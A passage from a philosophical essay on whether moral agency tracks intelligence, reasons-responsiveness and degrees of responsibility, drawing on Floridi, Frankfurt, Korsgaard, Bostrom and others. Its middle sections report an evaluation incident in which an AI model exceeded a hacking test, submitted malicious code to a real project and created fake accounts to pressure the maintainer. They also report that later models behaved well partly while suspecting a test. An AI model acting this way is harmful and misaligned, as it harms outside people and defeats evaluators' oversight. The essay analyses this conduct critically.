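The conclusion about modifiable tables conflicts with Floridi's view less than it seems to. Floridi says that calling a program a moral agent doesn't relieve its creator of responsibility, so a program can be the source of harm while its designer is to blame for releasing it. But he also hopes that accountable machines will let people stop searching for a responsible individual whenever something goes wrong. Grodzinsky and colleagues give a good reason to keep searching. A designer who lets a program rewrite itself has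 made a choice, and may have been able to foresee the harm even without foreseeing the particular rewrite.

### Judging by appearances

Coeckelbergh accuses Floridi and Sanders of lowering the threshold for moral agency and so giving up the intuition that humans have a special relationship to morality. He also doubts their claim to have escaped a human-centred point of view, because people decide what counts as a system. This second criticism is weak because people can define a measure without making it favour humans, as they did with temperature.

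Coeckelbergh agrees with Floridi and Sanders that moral practice can't depend on proof of what happens inside other minds. He argues that people already treat one another as responsible based on how others appear to them, and that even courts have no other basis for judgment. He proposes that we ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to machines to the extent that they appear to have human capacities such as free will. In 2009 he thought no robot appeared to be a moral agent, so people should blame users and designers for the harm robots did.

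This test sets a higher threshold than Floridi and Sanders do, since nobody would mistake an email filter for a person. But designers can manufacture appearances. A company could build a robot that apologized convincingly, and the apology might draw blame away from the company. Courts also use appearances as evidence about a defendant's mind, not as a substitute for it. If a defendant later admitted to faking insanity, people would conclude that the court was wrong, even though it had judged the appearance correctly.

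### Agency without intelligence

In 2013, Floridi described artificial agents as accountable sources of moral action that are not "cognitively intelligent". In 2025, he argued that AI in general is better understood as a new form of agency than as a form of intelligence. This is partly a difference over words, since many AI systems now have considerable intelligence if the word means success at achieving goals, regardless of understanding. But even in this sense, agency and intelligence don't always occur together.

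The email filter is an agent by Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but it is useful in only one environment, so its universal intelligence is tiny. By contrast, the enormous table of answers that imitates AIXI scores almost as high as AIXI but never changes. Someone who could see the table would not consider it adaptable, and so would not consider it an agent, but someone who saw only its behaviour would think it learned.

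A higher intelligence score therefore doesn't show that a system is closer to being a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. The filter has already crossed their threshold, and the table never crosses it for an observer who can see inside it. A low score also doesn't show that a system is harmless. A hospital's filter for urgent messages can contribute to a patient's death even if it is no more intelligent than a filter for advertisements.

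## Moral agency as control over one's own aims, and whether it has degrees

A learning email filter passes Floridi and Sanders's threshold for moral agency, although it never considers whether it should filter email at all. Many philosophers think moral agency begins only when a being can examine its own aims and resist or abandon some of them.

In a short post on the online forum LessWrong, draq connects this idea to intelligence by dividing intelligent systems into three levels. A system at the lowest level follows innate algorithms, as draq supposes a bacterium does. A system at the middle level has an innate goal and works out new ways to reach it, like the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A system at the highest level has no preset algorithms or goals and looks for its own goals. In draq's view, ethical questions apply only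 at the highest level, because a system with an innate goal has no need to ask whether the goal is right.

### Choosing a goal without already having one

A commenter called Emile asked what criterion such a system would use to choose between goals. In reply, draq said that the system defines the criterion itself, and imagined a paperclip maximizer that starts to ask why it makes paperclips. It might conclude that paperclips serve some greater good, which is then its real goal, or it might find them pointless and turn to something better. Emile replied that "better" needs a criterion too, and that a system with such a criterion already has something like a goal and is only choosing subgoals.

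This objection defeats the highest level as draq describes it. A mind with no standard could choose between making paperclips and curing malaria only by chance, and a goal chosen by chance is no more the mind's own than one a programmer installs.

In other comments, draq appealed to moral facts, which people perceive roughly as they perceive physical ones. Another commenter pointed out that successful predictions single out the correct physical theory, and asked what could single out one moral system. Draq replied that a moral system must be consistent and must not permit obvious wrongs, such as killing innocent children for no benefit. Philosophers do test moral theories this way. But if moral facts supply the criterion, the system discovers its goals instead of choosing them. It must also already care about doing what is right, or discovering moral facts will not give it any goals.

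A more modest version of draq's idea is still defensible. Control over one's aims can mean the ability to judge some of them by others and act on the result, even if nobody chose the aims they started with. Babies want milk and company before they choose anything. The student who gave up the piano for gardening, for example, probably judged one ambition by other things that mattered, such as enjoying each day.

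### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt described this ability in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires to do things and also second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients, without wanting to take it. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to lead to action. An addict has one if they want their desire to stay clean, rather than their craving, to determine what they do.

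Frankfurt calls a being without second-order volitions a wanton. He counts all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks some adults may be wantons too. A wanton addict may crave the drug and also want to avoid it, but doesn't care which desire they act on. An unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to avoid the drug, so when they act on the craving instead, their will is not free. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that freedom of the will differs from freedom of action. Nobody forces the unwilling addict to take the drug, but the addict acts on a desire they didn't want to act on.

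Intelligence alone doesn't make a being a person in Frankfurt's sense. He says that a wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it isn't a person because it doesn't care whether its desires are worth having. Second-order volitions don't have to be moral. A pickpocket who wished that pity for his victims would stop getting in his way would be a person by Frankfurt's definition.

The paperclip maximizer is a problem for Frankfurt's account. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with a lasting goal usually has a reason to protect that goal from change, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it later. A paperclip maximizer would therefore want its desire for paperclips to keep controlling what it does. That has the form of a second-order volition, so draq's standard example of a system without ethics seems to count as a person.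 Frankfurt could reply that the machine protects its desire only as a means to more paperclips and doesn't evaluate whether the desire is a good one to have. But then his theory would also have to require that a person can judge a desire by something other than how much having it helps to satisfy it.

It is also unclear why a second-order desire should count as what the whole person wants. If the wish to stay clean is one more desire, the addict can ask whether to side with it, then whether to side with the desire that settles that question, and so on. Greenspan discusses Frankfurt's later solution, that the series ends when someone is wholehearted, or has no remaining conflict about what to want. This does end the series, but a fanatic may be more wholehearted than someone who hesitates over a hard choice, without seeming to have better control over their aims. Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals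 Be Moral?* (2012), doubts that adding levels helps at all. He argues that if a motive can control a creature, so can the creature's thoughts about that motive.

### Becoming a single agent

Christine Korsgaard looks for the missing criterion in what it takes to act at all. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she holds that animals act on their instincts and can't question them. An antelope that sees a lion runs because it is afraid, but it can't ask whether fear is a good reason to run. People can ask this, so they need principles for deciding which impulses to follow. Korsgaard argues that if someone always gave in to the strongest impulse, the impulses would settle what happened and nobody would be choosing between them. By acting on principles, a person becomes a single agent to whom actions can belong. Following Kant, she thinks only principles that everyone could act on can achieve this.

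Even if choosing requires unity, unity does not obviously require morality. The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked Korsgaard about an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour that he fully endorses. She answered that if he kept reflecting, he would come to value humanity in everyone, because he can't value his code without valuing himself as a human being who sets his own ends. The Mafioso could still say that he values his own humanity but not a stranger's. The paperclip maximizer has a single goal, so few minds could be more unified, yet it is even less likely to be persuaded.

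McDonald objects that Korsgaard's account leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or imprudent acts. If good principles are what make someone an agent, a cruel act seems to be less than a full action. Korsgaard accepts that action comes in degrees and compares a bad action to a badly built house, which is still a house. But then a cruel act belongs less fully to the person who did it, which seems to excuse them. McDonald recommends that Kantians consider basing responsibility on Frankfurt's view instead.

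### Recognizing reasons and acting on them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) makes it easier to hold wrongdoers responsible, because it bases responsibility on what people are able to do, not on whether they did it well. As Coates and Swenson explain in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (2012), the theory bases responsibility on the process that led to an action, such as deliberation. This process must be receptive, meaning it lets the person recognize reasons, some of them moral, and reactive, meaning it can lead the person to act on those reasons.

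Receptivity has to follow an understandable pattern. If Eric thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but wouldn't see a price of $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason not to buy one, he has not grasped why the price matters. Reactivity requires much less, only one possible situation in which the same process would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason.

Coates and Swenson apply this to Marcia, who has promised to pick up a friend at the airport. She is depressed, can't get herself off the couch, and knows she is letting her friend down. She would get up if her apartment caught fire, or if a credible caller offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour. She is therefore reactive enough to bear some responsibility for the broken promise.

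Fischer and Ravizza defend the low standard by arguing that a process that can react to one reason can react to any, but an example from Alfred Mele casts doubt on this. He imagined a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that only a fire would drive him out of his house. The man meets the standard, but it would be harsh to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that terror triggers a different process, but the same may then be true of Marcia and the fire.

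They also require the process to be the person's own. Roughly, people must have come to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. This requirement excludes someone whose motives a neuroscientist has just secretly implanted. It doesn't require people to have chosen their first aims, so it avoids the problem that Emile found in draq's highest level.

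### When a right answer doesn't stop a wrong act

A recent incident shows how wide the gap can be between a machine recognizing a reason and acting on it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5, an AI model from Anthropic, internet access while testing its hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

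Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They paused the model just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its own work, adding up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either asked the model about the attack or let it continue. With about four signs added, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 signs.

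In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model looks receptive but not reactive. But its answers may not show even receptivity, because the theory concerns the process that actually produced the action. While attacking, the model often did not consider harm to real people. When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, its answers contained many bad arguments, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If answering a direct question and carrying out a long task are different processes, a good answer shows only that the question-answering process recognizes the reason.

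When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes replays by Anthropic in which the timing of a warning mattered. A note about harm to real people cut the chance of starting an attack from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. Weak reactivity requires only one situation in which the model acts on a sufficient reason, so Mythos 5 may well meet that standard. That suggests the standard is too low more than it suggests the model is responsible.

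### Does more intelligence bring better aims?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily work out which aims are right and adopt them. It might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

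The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning that theft is wrong would not stop a thief who had no desire to avoid wrongdoing. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at prediction and planning without being able to understand those facts fully. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he prefers.

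Much of the thesis follows from Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes good judgment about ends could reject the thesis without expecting machines to behave any differently. Universal intelligence and search efficiency also measure success at a goal regardless of whether the goal is worth having, so a high score on either is no evidence of good aims.

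The thesis is about what is possible, so it leaves open how often intelligence and good aims occur together. They might be correlated in people, who share a capacity for sympathy and usually grow up among others who correct them. Even so, people can use their understanding of others for bad ends. For example, a con artist is better at cheating his victims if he knows exactly what they feel.

Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence about AI models from a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Opus 4.8, a less capable model from the same company, tried in 8%. When Opus 4.8 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles, so greater ability may have removed those obstacles without adding restraint. Later models from the company almost never attacked, but they also suspected much more often that someone was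 testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), so we can't tell from this test whether their aims had improved.

Intelligence could lead to moral aims indirectly. Bostrom notes that an agent might make promise-keeping one of its final goals so that others would trust it enough to trade with it. This works only if others can check its goals and have something to offer it. Intelligence could also help an agent become compassionate, but the agent would have to want that first.

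Intelligence matters more directly for receptivity. A toddler who can't foresee that a shove will make someone fall can't treat the fall as a reason not to shove. Moral agency on Fischer and Ravizza's account therefore requires some ability to predict and reason, though no amount of it guarantees that the agent will act on the reasons it recognizes.

### Inside the circle

Receptivity and reactivity both come in degrees, but moral agency might still be all or nothing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls introduced the term "range property" for a property that a thing has if it falls anywhere within a certain range. His example is being inside a circle. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but they are all equally inside it. Moral agency could have the same structure, so that everyone above some minimum of self-control and understanding is equally a moral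 agent.

Rawls used the idea to answer a different question, which was who is entitled to equal justice. He thought that a capacity for a sense of justice, above a minimum, was enough, and that people with a greater capacity deserved no greater protection. He also included infants, because they normally develop the capacity later. That would be a strange rule for moral agency, since people don't treat a baby's future capacity as a reason to blame it for what it does now.

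We can define a range property on any scale. "Taller than 150 centimetres" is one, but differences in height above that level may still matter. A range property therefore needs a reason for ignoring the variation inside the range. For Rawls's case, Ian Carter argues that respecting people involves declining to measure their moral capacities once they have reached the minimum. This is a good reason not to make citizens take a test of conscience before they may vote or give evidence in court. It is a reason for treating people as equals, but it doesn't show that their capacities are equal.

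The law combines a threshold with degrees of responsibility. The age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and Wales and 14 in Germany. A child's mind doesn't change suddenly at either age, but courts need a rule they can apply. Above the threshold, they still usually punish a teenager less than an adult for the same crime. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, think that criminal law reflects central assumptions about moral responsibility. If it does, a sharp legal line is compatible with a gradual change in the capacities that justify it.

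Immanuel Kant's theory has more trouble accounting for degrees of responsibility. According to *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, he regarded every human action as either entirely free or entirely determined by nature, which leaves no obvious room for partial responsibility. The paper examines three attempts to solve this problem within Kant's framework and rejects them all.

### More and less responsible

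Whether someone is a moral agent, whether they are responsible for a particular act, and how much blame they deserve are separate questions. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold that a person either meets or doesn't, and allow only blame to vary by degree. Coates and Swenson argue that responsibility also comes in degrees.

| Person | What they did | What would have changed the outcome | Source of reduced responsibility |
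| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcia, depressed | Broke a promise to pick up a friend | A fire, or an offer of a million dollars | Mainly low reactivity |
| Thomas | Broke the same promise to rewatch a favourite film | Slightly different television, or feeling a little less lazy | None |
| Alexandra, aged 14 | Robbed a convenience store | Noticing a security camera | Mainly low receptivity |
| Davis, aged 37 | Robbed another convenience store | Noticing a security camera | None |

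Coates and Swenson measure reactivity by how different the world would have had to be for the person to act on a sufficient reason. Philosophers call these alternatives possible worlds, and a world is closer the less it differs from the real one. Marcia gets up only in distant worlds, while Thomas gets up in a close one, so he is more responsible. Alexandra and Davis are equally close to worlds in which they notice a camera and leave. Coates and Swenson explain the difference between them by receptivity, because a 14-year-old usually recognizes a narrower range of moral reasons and applies them less consistently. They add that teenagers have more trouble controlling their impulses.

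Closeness is an imperfect measure of control. If a duller film would have got Thomas to the airport, he might have gone because staying home was less attractive, not because he gave his promise more weight. A worse friend, who would keep a promise only if someone offered him a fortune, would be as far from going as Marcia is, so he would get the same reduction in blame even though he has no illness and simply doesn't care.

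The answer may depend partly on how the person came to be that way. Coates and Swenson discuss a racist who can hardly recognize the reasons to treat people equally because he has spent years choosing to think hateful thoughts. They hold him responsible for those choices, so they don't think his responsibility now is greatly reduced. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was somewhat less responsible than one today, because his culture made those reasons harder to recognize. The same reasoning would apply to the callous friend if he had made himself callous, but not if he had always been that way.

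Dana Nelkin argued in 2016 that even a precise measure of responsiveness to reasons would not fully determine blame, which also depends on how difficult the right act is and how much the person would have to sacrifice. Suppose two people can each save a stranger, one by making a phone call and the other by giving up a kidney. Refusing to make the call is much worse, even if both people recognize and respond to reasons equally well. A scale of moral agency can't measure this difference, which comes from what the situation demands of each person.

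Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, argues that individual actions are free to the extent that the agent, when performing them, was sensitive to the reasons for or against them. On this view, one person can act more freely in the morning than late at night, and a child can be largely responsible for hitting a brother but hardly at all for believing a clever advertisement. Assigning degrees to actions is more plausible than giving each person a single level of moral agency.

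### Moral motives without responsibility

Rowlands thinks some animals act for moral reasons, although nobody should hold them responsible. He calls such an animal a moral subject, to distinguish it from a moral agent. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most came to prefer a different chain that gave less food and no shock. One monkey stopped pulling either chain for 12 days.

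The monkeys may have acted to end their own discomfort at the other animal's distress. They could still have had a moral motive, because people who help others are often uncomfortable when they see suffering too. Rowlands holds that an emotion can be a moral reason if it responds to something that really matters morally, such as another creature's pain, even if the animal can't explain or examine the emotion. Korsgaard would deny this, since an animal that can't question its motives can't treat them as reasons. The monkeys' behaviour doesn't settle this dispute, because the two disagree about what counts as a reason.

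If Rowlands is right, moral motivation and moral responsibility can develop separately. A two-year-old may comfort his crying sister but not be blameworthy when he ignores her, and an adult may be fully responsible for an act that has no moral motive. Rowlands's category differs from Floridi's because Floridi's includes search-and-rescue dogs that have no moral motive.

### Grading machines

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) proposes a spectrum of moral agency that includes language models. A system's place on the spectrum depends on how well it weighs options, keeps to its values, adjusts to new reasons and corrects its own inconsistencies. Porter presented models with moral dilemmas and then introduced personal relationships, social pressure or a request to reconsider. The models ran with randomness turned off, so that the same prompt would always produce the same answer. Porter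 took their ability to revise their judgments as evidence of a limited form of free will that is compatible with fully determined behaviour.

The test does not reliably distinguish good revisions from bad ones. Someone who says they would save five strangers over one, then changes that answer under pressure from friends, may be responding to a reason or just giving in. Porter's hypothesis would fail if a model never changed its answers, yet refusing to change is sometimes the right response. Porter also describes the models as experiencing psychological discomfort when they find a contradiction, while holding that they lack consciousness. The results show only that the models can correct a contradiction.

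The larger problem is that these are answers to questions, and Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack that it then carried out. A better assessment would place a system in situations where a moral reason conflicts with its task, then report separately how often it recognizes the reason and how often it acts on it. It would also distinguish moral reasons from other reasons for behaving well. Alexandra and Davis would have left the store if they had noticed a camera, but this shows that they fear arrest, not that they respect the owner. Similarly, a model might behave well only when it suspects a test, so a low rate of misconduct in tests may lead us to overestimate its reactivity to moral reasons.

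Even with these improvements, the results would be two rates for a particular set of situations. They would help us decide how much freedom to give a system, but would not show whether it deserves blame. On some views, deserving blame also requires consciousness, and on Fischer and Ravizza's view it requires that the system see itself as a fair target of praise and blame.

### Being owed something

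A low grade for moral agency doesn't mean that people may treat a system however they like. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue there is a realistic possibility that by around 2035 some AI systems will be moral patients, or beings that can be wronged. Possible bases include consciousness and what they call robust agency, which may arise from certain forms of planning, reasoning and choosing actions.

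Robust agency differs from moral agency. A system could plan for its own projects, and perhaps have interests that others should respect, without being able to recognize a moral reason. It would then resemble a young child or an animal, which people can wrong but shouldn't blame. A system could also reliably recognize moral reasons and act on them while having no interests of its own. We might then trust its conduct without having any obligations to it.

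Mistakes about moral agency and moral patiency also have different consequences. People who wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent may blame it for harm that its makers should answer for, while those who wrongly deny that it is a moral patient may hurt it. Long and colleagues warn that wrongly treating a machine as a moral patient is harmful too, because people could sacrifice their own interests, or those of animals, for systems that have none. They therefore recommend that AI companies assess their systems directly for consciousness and robust agency. Testing whether a system can control its aims for moral reasons would not be a substitute, since a newborn baby is a moral patient but would fail the test completely.
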